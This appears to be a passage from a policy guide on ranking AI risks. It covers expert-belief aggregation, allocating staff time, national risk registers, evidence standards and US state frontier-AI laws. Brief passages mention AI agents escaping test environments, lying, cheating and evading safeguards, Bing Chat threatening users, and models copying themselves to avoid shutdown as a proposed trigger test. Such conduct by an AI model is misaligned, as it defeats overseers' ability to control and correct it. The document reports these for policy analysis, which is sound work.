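Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. If you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star judging by those sides is one in three. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, which here is 1/6 because you have seen one star on a die with six sides. Plausibility is the weight left after removing the evidence against the claim, which here is 4/6 because two sides are blank and the other four could be stars. The gap between the two comes from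 the three sides you haven't seen.

An expert's view of a catastrophe can be split in the same way into evidence for, evidence against and ignorance, which add up to 1:

Belief = evidence for

Plausibility = evidence for + ignorance

probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

An expert who says 25% may have thought the matter through and consider catastrophe unlikely, which could be written as 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance. But an expert who knows hardly anything could also say 25%, meaning 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance.

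#### Two experts combined

Lohn works through an example with two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The combined estimate depends on how the official interprets the other 85% and 80% and treats conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule removes the conflicting belief and scales up what remains, while Yager's rule counts the conflicting belief as ignorance.

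| What the rest of each expert's view means | Rule | Belief | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.419 | 0.503 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.408 | 0.516 | 0.59 |

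The second and third rows come from multiplying the experts' figures. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule leaves the two agreement weights unchanged. Dempster's rule divides them by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which raises the weight on catastrophe from 0.03 to 0.042.

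In the last two rows, the official trusts each expert only 30% and moves the other 70% to ignorance. The first expert's 0.15 and 0.85 become 0.045 and 0.255, and the second's 0.20 and 0.80 become 0.06 and 0.24. It seems odd that trusting the experts less should raise Belief in a catastrophe from 0.042 to 0.078. But the official's doubts apply to everything the experts say, including their reassurance. When both were fully reliable, each expert's small worry ran into the other's large confidence that nothing would happen, and most of it disappeared as conflict. Now there is a 70% chance that the other expert's view tells the official nothing, so most of the worry survives:

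0.045 × 0.06 + 0.045 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.076

Dempster's rule then divides this by 1 minus the conflict, which is now much smaller at 0.026, to give 0.078. The evidence against a catastrophe falls from 0.958 to 0.419. An official who says "I don't trust any of these people" therefore has no grounds for concluding that the risk is low.

Trusting the experts less raises Belief only up to a point. In this example, Belief peaks at about 0.106, when each expert is about 60% reliable. It falls to 0.032 at 10% reliability, and at zero reliability there is no evidence left.

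#### What can go wrong

The Belief of 0.042 is somewhat suspect because it is far below both experts' estimates. Lohn notes that ignorance works like a starting probability of 50%, so 15% and 20% both count as evidence against a catastrophe. Few people would start at 50% for something that has never happened. If the official started at 1%, the two estimates would count as independent evidence for a catastrophe, and the earlier formula for separate evidence would put its probability at 81%.

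Lohn concedes that the rules can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers, and that no rule is right for every case. In a well-known paradox from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure of concussion. Both give a brain tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and makes the tumour certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule assigns almost all the weight to ignorance, which is more sensible here.

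Both rules also assume that the experts are independent. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is related to the geometric mean. With the two 30% reliable experts, it gives a Belief of 0.052, between their separate figures of 0.045 and 0.06. Logarithmic pooling is probably the better choice for most panels of AI researchers.

The inputs are still guesses, and Lohn warns officials to be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. Analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities, so Belief and Plausibility could be less accurate. But judging how reliable a witness is may be easier than judging whether the witness is right. Lohn also expects that so much ignorance about AI could produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures and encourage more aggressive policy. High Plausibility only weakly supports such a policy, however. Almost anything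 that nobody understands is plausible in this sense, so a committee that ranked risks by Plausibility would put the least studied ones first.

#### Two more questions for a witness

Lohn wants officials to keep asking for a probability and to add two questions:

1. How strong is the evidence that this will happen?
2. How strong is the evidence that it won't?

If a witness answers 0.05 and 0.15, the remaining 0.8 is ignorance and the implied probability of a catastrophe is 25% (0.05 divided by 0.20). If the same witness has just told the committee that the probability is 5%, they have probably confused the probability of a catastrophe with the strength of the evidence for it, and the committee should ask which they meant.

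The answers could also explain part of the gap between 25% and 0.1%. Lohn shows that the two groups could in principle have exactly the same Belief:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

If these were their real views, more argument about how AI might kill everyone would be a waste of time, and the committee should ask the sceptics what makes them so confident that it won't. Lohn doubts that the two groups' Beliefs are equal, since the concerned group found the arguments for catastrophe more persuasive. But nobody asked either group the two questions, and their probabilities alone can't show whether their Beliefs are equal.

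## Dividing attention among the risks

An official who has a rough probability and size for each risk can rank the risks, but the ranking doesn't settle how to divide time among them. The first day of work on a neglected risk may do more good than the hundredth day on the worst one.

### Equal marginal returns

Economists recommend dividing effort so that the last hour spent on each risk does the same amount of good, a rule called equal marginal returns. If one more hour on biological weapons would do more good than the last hour on fraud, the official should move an hour from fraud to biological weapons. The formula for the value of effort still applies, but to the next hour instead of the whole effort.

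The rule favours a split because returns usually diminish. A committee's staff read the best briefing and call the best witness first, so each later hour on the same risk adds less. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) guessed that for causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much good.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to divide among ten causes, and giving a cause ten times the money always does twice the good. The first million does 5 units of good if it goes to the best cause and 1 unit if it goes to any of the others. Putting all $10 million into the best cause would do 10 units of good, while giving each cause $1 million would do 5 + 9 = 14. The ideal split gives the best cause about $5.3 million, ten times as much as each of the others, and does 15.7 units of good.

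Diminishing returns favor splitting time between risks, but concentrating on one can do more good if each risk takes a fixed amount of time to learn. Suppose an office has 100 days for two equally serious risks, and the good it does on each grows with the square root of the days spent. Spending 50 days on each does 41% more good than spending 100 days on one. Now suppose staff must first spend 40 days learning about each risk they work on, and only the remaining days do any good. Working on both leaves 10 useful days for each, while working on one leaves 60, so concentrating does 22% more good. In this example, concentrating is better whenever learning about a risk takes more than a third of the total time.

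A legislator with a single adviser may therefore do best to pick one AI risk, while a large regulator can cover several. Similarly, *Worldview Diversification*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recommends dividing large sums among causes but accepts that smaller donors can sensibly focus on one.

### Two views and 100 staff-days

Suppose a committee's staff have 100 days for loss of control, job losses and child safety, and the good they do grows with the logarithm of the days spent on each:

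good done = value of the risk × ln(days)

If each doubling of the days spent on a risk helps equally, going from 10 days to 20 helps as much as going from 40 to 80. One more day then adds roughly the value assigned to that risk divided by the days already spent on it. The last day spent on each risk therefore does equal good when days are allocated in proportion to the risks' values.

The committee has heard two views, each of which divides 100 points of value among the risks. View A gives 70 to loss of control, 20 to jobs and 10 to child safety. View B gives the same risks 5, 45 and 50. Because the points add up to 100, each risk's points are also the best number of days to spend on it for someone who is sure of that view. A committee that thinks each view is equally likely to be right should average the points, which gives 37.5, 32.5 and 30 days.

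Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. The table shows the regret for four ways of dividing the days.

| Days on loss of control, jobs and child safety | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A: 70, 20, 10 | 0 | 104 |
| Follow B: 5, 45, 50 | 152 | 0 |
| Even mix: 37.5, 32.5, 30 | 23 | 30 |
| Minimax regret: 35, 33.5, 31.5 | 27 | 27 |

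A regret of 23 is as bad as losing 21 of the 100 days and spending the rest perfectly. A regret of 104 is as bad as losing 65 days, and 152 is as bad as losing 78. The even mix is never the best choice, but it avoids the two larger losses.

The last row minimises the largest regret. The even mix does slightly worse if B is right, so the committee moves a few days towards B until the regret is the same under both views. This rule differs from the maximin strategy that Tokson recommends, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, regardless of regret. Moving from the even mix lowers the largest regret only from 30 to 27, which is worth about three days, so most of the benefit comes from mixing the views at all.

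#### For and against minimax regret

The economist Charles Manski has long studied decisions like this one. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) uses the term "dueling certitudes" for contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions, and wants officials to be able to choose a policy without first deciding which theory to accept. Minimax regret lets them do so. According to *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023), a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. A maximum regret of 27 is not that small, since it means wasting nearly a quarter of the staff's time, but no other division guarantees a smaller maximum.

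Minimax regret can also lead to a split when returns don't diminish. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows this for a choice between two options. Suppose a fund must support work on jobs, child safety or both, and each dollar does as much good as the last. If jobs are the better cause, giving them nothing would lose 60 units of good. The loss from giving child safety nothing, if it is the better cause, would be 30.

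share for jobs = loss from neglecting jobs ÷ (loss from neglecting jobs + loss from neglecting child safety)

Jobs therefore get 60 ÷ 90, or two thirds, of the money. If child safety turns out to be the better cause, the fund loses two thirds of 30, which is 20. If jobs are the better cause, it loses one third of 60, which is also 20, so the regret is the same either way. A fund that had to support only one cause would choose jobs and risk a regret of 30.

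Minimax regret does not use probabilities. If the committee thought view A had only a 10% chance of being right, averaging the views by probability would give loss of control 11.5 days, but minimax regret would still give it 35. Minimax regret also gives advocates a reason to exaggerate. An advocate who persuades the fund that neglecting jobs could cause a loss of 270 units instead of 60 raises the share for jobs from two thirds to 90%. The method is best used only when officials have no idea which view is more likely and have checked the size of the possible losses.

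### When one risk's stakes swamp the rest

The two views looked fairly balanced because each had only 100 points. Someone worried about extinction might reject that limit, since extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Suppose work on loss of control is worth 1,000,000 points under view A instead of 70, and the committee gives view A only a 1% chance of being right. The weighted average is then about 10,005 points for loss of control, 45 for jobs and 50 for child safety, so loss of control gets 99 of the 100 days. Minimax regret leaves the other two risks less than a tenth of a day between them.

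Diminishing returns are a reason to give smaller risks some attention, but Karnofsky accepts that they probably aren't enough when one view's opportunities look orders of magnitude better than the rest. He also notes that some people would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so had a more than 99% chance of being wrong. Philosophers call this fanaticism. The arithmetic behind it is correct, so an official who rejects the conclusion has to change the values, the evidence or the method.

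#### Limiting the stakes

An official can cap how much any outcome counts. With a cap of 1,000 points, loss of control gets 14 days in this example, and with a cap of 10,000 it gets 53. The result therefore depends largely on the cap, and it is hard to justify one cap over another.

A cap also makes the official treat a disaster that reaches it and one ten times worse as equally bad. The federal employees in Toma and Bell's study gave too little weight to scale without meaning to, and officials using a cap would do so deliberately. A cap is still defensible for a legislature, whose members answer to living voters, but they should admit that it is a value judgment.

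#### Discounting weak evidence

An alternative is to adjust extraordinary claims towards what seemed likely beforehand, with a discount that grows with the size of the claim. This is reasonable if wilder claims are more often wrong. Moving the same fraction of the way towards every claim would still let extreme figures dominate. In the earlier example, an official who expected $2 billion of harm a year moved a fifth of the way towards an advocate's figure. If the advocate had claimed $8 trillion, the official's new estimate would have been about $1.6 trillion.

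It is hard to know how fast the discount should grow with the size of the claim. Karnofsky compared campaigns for caged hens with malaria prevention and found that the hen campaigns did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a person's. He thought a correction for weak evidence would narrow the gap, but was unsure by how much. If an official's discount always grew as fast as the claim, no evidence could persuade them of a real catastrophe, so the discount should also depend on the quality of the evidence.

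#### Giving each view a fixed share

Coefficient Giving divides its money among four sets of assumptions, which it calls worldviews, instead of using the weighted sum. One focuses on measurable gains in health and income, another on preventing catastrophes, and a third on scientific progress, while a fourth includes animals. The foundation sets the shares mainly by how credible it finds each worldview, because it doubts that one scale can measure them all. It has no precise formula for this and accepts that it won't do the most good by any single standard.

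In the staff-days example, letting each view's supporters allocate half the days produces the even mix. If view A's supporters claimed a million points for loss of control, they could still allocate only their own 50 days.

Karnofsky defends sharing with a thought experiment in which people with different values agree on how to use money before they know which of them will control most of it. Suppose ten times the money does only twice the good. By sharing, the person who ends up with most of the money would lose half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while everyone else would gain a great deal. So they might all agree to share. The argument is weaker for a public official, who spends other people's money and may have a legal duty to deal with one risk before another.

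Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that fixed shares waste opportunities when conditions change. An invented example shows why. Suppose ten days of staff time can produce:

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6 model tests | 2 model tests |
| Child safety | 2 investigations | 6 investigations |

If an office moves ten days from child safety to loss of control this year and ten days back next year, it gains four tests and four investigations overall. Supporters of both causes should want this, but a rule that fixes each cause's share of days every year forbids it.

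Letting the two sides trade would solve the problem, but Sempere worries that the terms would then depend on who negotiates better. He would rather estimate the relative value of work in different areas and use the same values every year. He works for an organisation that develops such estimates, and he acknowledges that they are still very rudimentary for speculative long-term causes. Until they improve, fixed shares with room for trades seem more practical for AI risk. For example, a committee could let members who care about different risks swap hearing dates between sessions.

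### How governments have ranked unlike risks

#### The Environmental Protection Agency

In 1986, Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked 75 of its professionals to compare 31 environmental problems. They considered cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and effects on welfare such as poor visibility and acid rain damage to statues. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, came out in 1987.

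The staff concluded that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than their own estimates of risk. The encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk* reports that the staff rated indoor air pollution and global warming as relatively high risks and hazardous waste sites as relatively low, while polls showed that the public ranked them the other way round. The public had little concern about global warming in 1987, so opinion polls may also be a poor guide to AI priorities.

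But a low ranking wasn't necessarily a reason to do less. A summary in the newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News points out that the agency's existing work may have kept some problems small. A ranking of the risk that remains doesn't show what would happen if the work stopped, or how much good another hour of it would do. Similarly, the risk of an AI chatbot helping someone make a weapon could rank low because a safeguard is preventing it.

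Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked outside scientists to review the exercise. The EPA Science Advisory Board (1990) compared the risks again using newer data. Reilly also wanted it to examine ways of reducing the major risks and recommend better methods for comparing those options, which brought the exercise closer to what a decision-maker needs. The board's Relative Risk Reduction Strategies Committee made ten recommendations, but it also discussed the problems in ranking risks.

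Other governments went on to rank risks themselves, and Konisky's *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* reviews the health rankings they produced. People who wanted a cost-benefit test for every environmental protection also used the 1987 report to support their case, which its staff may not have intended. An official who commissions a ranking of AI risks should expect lobbyists to quote the bottom of the list as well as the top.

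#### The UK's risk register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal security assessment, covers dangers as different as floods, terrorism and pandemics. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes how officials score 95 risks, including 8 linked scenarios, from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. For each risk, they score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Panels of outside experts challenge the assessments.

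The likelihood bands in the UK's National Risk Register run from below 0.2% to above 25%. A pandemic from an unknown disease is in the 5% to 25% band and has the highest impact score. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a cyberattack on data centres is in the same likelihood band but has only a moderate impact score, which means up to 200 deaths.

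The likelihood scores are not directly comparable, because officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, since malicious threats change faster. An attack with a 10% chance in two years would get the same score as a flood with a 10% chance in five, even though the attack's chance over five years would be about 23% if the yearly chance stayed constant. The impact score depends only on the most severe of seven kinds of consequence, so a risk that is catastrophic in one way can score the same as one that is catastrophic in several.

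AI has no score of its own among the 95 risks in the register. The UK government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers AI along with climate change, fraud and the dominance of global technology companies. Officials must still explain how AI worsens the sudden events in the register, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier.

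In February 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about adding loss of control to the register. He said such scenarios were already in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The public matrix therefore doesn't show how the government compares loss of control with a pandemic.

Calling AI a chronic risk suits gradual job losses better than a sudden loss of control. A sudden loss of control would fit the government's definition of an acute risk, a discrete event that needs an emergency response. By October, ministers were preparing for such an event. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It would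 make sense to score that scenario alongside the other emergencies and keep AI's slower effects in the chronic analysis.

An Australian exercise suggests that this is feasible. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes how 64 experts used the UK's method to assess five national-scale AI threats, including unreliable AI agents. They concluded that Australia's existing safeguards were inadequate. The scores would still depend on expert judgement, with the same problems as surveys of AI experts.

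The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued after the 2023 edition that the register should also assess vulnerability, including how well existing safeguards work and how fast each risk would unfold. This would show where the country is least prepared, which is often where additional work helps most.

#### Sorting risks by the response they need

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published a different approach in November. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts AI risks by the kind of response they need:

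| Situation | Main response |
|---|---|
| Frequent harm that spreads quickly | Rapid response and containment |
| Effects that build up slowly | Continued monitoring and early adjustment |
| Widespread harm that is hard to reverse | Tests and limits before release, with a way to shut the system down |
| Everything else | Routine oversight and periodic review |

Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in the rules, but this part of the scheme doesn't obviously favour those companies. It helps an official assign different risks to different teams, since a fraud unit and a model-testing laboratory hardly compete for staff, though the official still has to divide the budget between them.

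### Measures that serve several risks

An official who can't decide between two risks can look for work that helps with both. At the even mix in the staff-days example, an extra day on loss of control is worth 1.87 points if view A is right but only 0.13 if view B is right. The table compares this with a day on a shared measure that does 40% as much for each risk as a day devoted to that risk.

| Extra day spent on | Value if A is right | Value if B is right | Average |
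|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1.87 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Jobs | 0.62 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Child safety | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Shared measure | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.20 |

The shared measure has the higher average value, and it is worth about the same under both views. With three risks, it has the higher average if it does just over a third as much for each risk as a day dedicated to that risk would. If it does nothing for jobs, it has to do more than half as much for each of the other two.

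*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI law, and several of the remedies seem to address multiple risks. Mandatory incident reporting could reveal both an agent that escaped its test environment and a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. Legal powers to inspect models and protection for whistleblowers would also help with more than one risk. None of the three would do much about job losses, so an official should ask which risks a "general" safety measure covers.

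Such measures still need much work. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, using information up to August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

The UK already prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. A flood and a cyberattack can both cut off essential services, for example, so the government keeps stockpiles and expert response teams. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends doing the same for AI. A government would write a broad set of scenarios, list the capabilities each would require, and choose those that are useful in many scenarios or give cheap protection against the worst ones. It would revisit the list when pre-agreed warning signs appeared. According to the paper, governments without such a process tend to react to whichever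 risk is currently prominent.

A capability can look useful in every scenario simply because the planners imagined similar futures. Aldane (2026) reports in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that Britain's Government Office for Science has developed five AI scenarios for testing policies. A committee could ask advocates of different risks to suggest scenarios missing from a set like this.

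Protection against the worst scenarios also needs to be a separate item on the list. A measure that only helps prevent an engineered pandemic would score badly on usefulness across scenarios, but it could still be well worth a small sum.

### Time spent on learning more

The committee could spend some of the 100 days finding out which view is right. If it starts out thinking A and B equally likely, the even mix has an average regret of about 26.6. Knowing for certain which view is right would remove all of that regret, so the committee could spend up to 23 days finding out and still do better than with the even mix.

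Real studies are rarely so conclusive. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of pointing to the correct view, whichever that is. If it points to A, the committee should spend 57, 25 and 18 days on the three risks. If it points to B, the committee should spend 18, 40 and 42 days. The average regret falls to about 17.9, which makes the study worth at most 8 days. If the study takes 15 days, the committee should skip it and divide the time as before.

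A study helps officials divide their time among risks only if its results could change that division. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises funders to support research that reduces "decision-relevant uncertainty". It also considers safety research, monitoring systems and standards for testing AI useful across many scenarios. Monitoring is especially attractive because it can protect people while it produces evidence. An incident register, for example, could help officials stop a harmful product this year and decide next year whether child safety or loss of control needs more of their time.

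If A and B disagree only about values, such as how much future generations matter, the committee should save the days it would have spent on research and vote on how to divide its attention among the risks.

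## Acting now or waiting for more evidence

A committee that commissions a study also has to decide what to do until the results arrive. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced this choice in September 2024, when the legislature sent him SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. According to Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the bill would mainly have required companies that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols. It would also have created a state board to oversee such models.

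Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power and ignored how people used them, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that Newsom had called the risks urgent while asking for caution, and rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked evidence.

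### How much evidence a law needs

Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued the same year that "highly committal policy" needs strong evidence of the risk it addresses, because lawmakers who don't understand a risk may pass a law that does more harm than good. Their statement appeared on the website of Stanford RegLab, a Stanford group that studies regulation. They wanted research on marginal risk, which is how much AI adds to existing dangers, such as attackers finding information with a search engine. They also asked for more openness from developers and better ways to monitor harm after a model's release.

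Supporters of evidence-based policy have since made these requests more specific. They want policy to help produce evidence as well as follow it, by encouraging testing before release, making companies disclose their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable but argues that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to get. Companies publish what suits them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

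Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research as a way to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues worry that the AI industry will do the same. They point out that the 2024 statement didn't list the company ties of five of the seventeen researchers behind it. It later included a general notice that some authors had other affiliations. Krueger, the founder of Evitable, also has outside interests.

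Casper and colleagues propose different standards of evidence for substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers work and is more like a rule requiring nutrition labels. They argue that because process regulation produces evidence, weak evidence is a reason to adopt it, even though it can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation. They list fifteen process measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one at the national level, a government AI institute.

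They also defend the cost and computing thresholds that Newsom disliked, arguing that a badly chosen threshold in a process rule would at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

This settles much of the dispute, since both sides want more testing, disclosure and monitoring. But it is hard to say where process regulation ends. Registering a model costs little, a yearly audit costs much more, and a rule that companies must follow their own safety plans could stop a release. So even when supporters call a measure process regulation, an official should ask what burden it would impose if the risk turned out not to exist.

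#### Relaxing the standard itself

A 2026 post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against accepting weaker evidence for every kind of law in order to address AI risk, even though its author is very worried about extinction from AI. Science, like a court, excludes some good evidence so that people with different biases can agree on the result, which makes it slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. But a government that acts on speculation about AI could also act on speculation about medicine. The author expects looser standards to lead to "vaccine bans and other destructive crackpottery" more often than to good AI rules.

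The author also concedes that strict standards could be fatal with AI, because research can't keep up. In a randomised trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When it tried to study tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. The author still hopes that scientists can agree in time, partly because they can now study thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards.

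### When waiting is better

Suppose an AI risk has a 5% chance of being real and would cause 1,000 units of harm if it is. Acting now costs 10 units and would halve the harm. On average, acting now averts 5% × 1,000 × 50% = 25 units of harm, for a net gain of 15.

Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal for certain whether the risk is real. The official would then have to pay the 10 only if it is, but late action might avert less of the harm:

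gain from waiting = 5% × (1,000 × share of the harm that late action averts − 10)

If late action still averts half the harm, the gain from waiting is 24.5, so waiting is better. If it averts only a fifth, the gain is 9.5 and acting now is better. The two choices are equal when late action averts 31% of the harm. The table shows how this threshold changes with the other numbers.

| Change to the example | Net gain from acting now | Waiting is better if late action averts more than |
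|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 31% |
| Acting costs 20 | 5 | 12% |
| Acting costs 2 | 23 | 46% |
| The risk has a 20% chance of being real | 90 | 46% |
| The harm would be 10,000 | 240 | 48% |

The larger the risk and the cheaper the measure, the stronger the case for acting now rather than waiting for more evidence. An official can ask anyone who calls a risk urgent what share of the harm could still be prevented by acting later.

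The example assumes that the evidence will arrive and will be conclusive. Suppose instead that a year of research would detect a real risk 80% of the time, but give a false alarm 20% of the time when there is no risk. An official who waited would miss some real dangers and pay to prevent some imaginary ones, so waiting would be better only if late action averted more than 43% of the harm. If nobody collects evidence, waiting is better only if late action works better than early action, which is unlikely. An official who wants to wait should therefore know who will collect the evidence and which results would lead to action.

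A temporary law is sometimes better than either a permanent law or waiting. Suppose only 2 of the cost of 10 falls in the first year, and officials could end the law after that year if the risk turned out not to be real. With a 5% chance that the risk is real, the expected cost would be 2 + 5% × 8 = 2.4, which raises the net gain from acting now to 22.6. Legislatures often find it hard to repeal laws, so they could give this one an expiry date and renew it only if the evidence supports doing so.

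### How high stakes lower the bar

In the original example, acting now is worthwhile if the risk has more than a 2% chance of being real, because 2% × 500 = 10. If the harm were 10,000, a chance above 0.1% would be enough. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) gives the general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Some institutions already set the burden of proof this way. In examples Price quotes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, an emergency room investigates many people who aren't having a heart attack to avoid missing someone who is, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. For a risk to the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights. People who dismiss the danger from AI would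 have to be extremely confident to meet that standard.

One objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but the use of such estimates in policy is disputed. The rule also applies to harm that a law might cause. If slower AI development would delay cures for major diseases, the calculation should include that harm.

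Price's rule is most persuasive as a reason to investigate a risk, because an investigation is usually much less burdensome than a restriction. It is less useful for choosing between AI risks, since several of them could easily meet such a low standard.

### Commitments that take effect when a test is met

Officials who can't agree to act now may still agree to a trigger commitment, which specifies a test and what must happen if a model meets it. For example, a legislature could require a developer to withhold a model until better safeguards are in place if an independent evaluator finds that the model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. A sceptic who thinks no model will meet the test gives up little by agreeing.

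Trigger commitments can also save time. Suppose a law passed after bad news would avert only 20% of the harm because the legislature takes so long to act, while a trigger law already in place would avert 40%. In the earlier example, having the trigger law would raise the gain from waiting to 19.5 from 9.5, which is more than the 15 from acting now.

Whoever sets the test has a lot of power. A company can choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach, or raise the threshold when a model gets close. An advocate who wants immediate restrictions could propose a threshold that existing models already reach. Legislators have less at stake in any single release, but a test they write into law may be out of date within a year.

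If the company tests its own model, it could also game the check by using a weaker version, stopping early, or avoiding the questions most likely to reveal a problem. Computing power is easier to measure than a dangerous ability, but a developer could train a model just below a computing limit, and better methods could make that model as dangerous as a larger one. A committee should therefore ask an independent evaluator to try to game a proposed test before it becomes law.

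### What the state laws require

Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he had turned to Fei-Fei Li, one of the researchers behind the 2024 statement, and others for a scientific analysis of advanced models. SB 53 cites the resulting expert report, so waiting produced something useful. The absence of an AI catastrophe in California that year doesn't show that the veto was right, because a small risk would probably not have caused one in a single year.

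New York and Illinois followed. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent safety audits.

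| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
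| Maximum penalty for breaking the main safety rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and their heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws effectively set a national standard, because the main developers operate in all three states.

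#### Who sets and checks the thresholds

These are mostly process laws. Each requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to reduce the danger. Such a framework can work as a trigger commitment, but the developer sets the test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose new model is about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold and explain why.

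Publication at least lets journalists and legislators notice the change. The $1 million fine for breaking a framework is a weaker deterrent, since it is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

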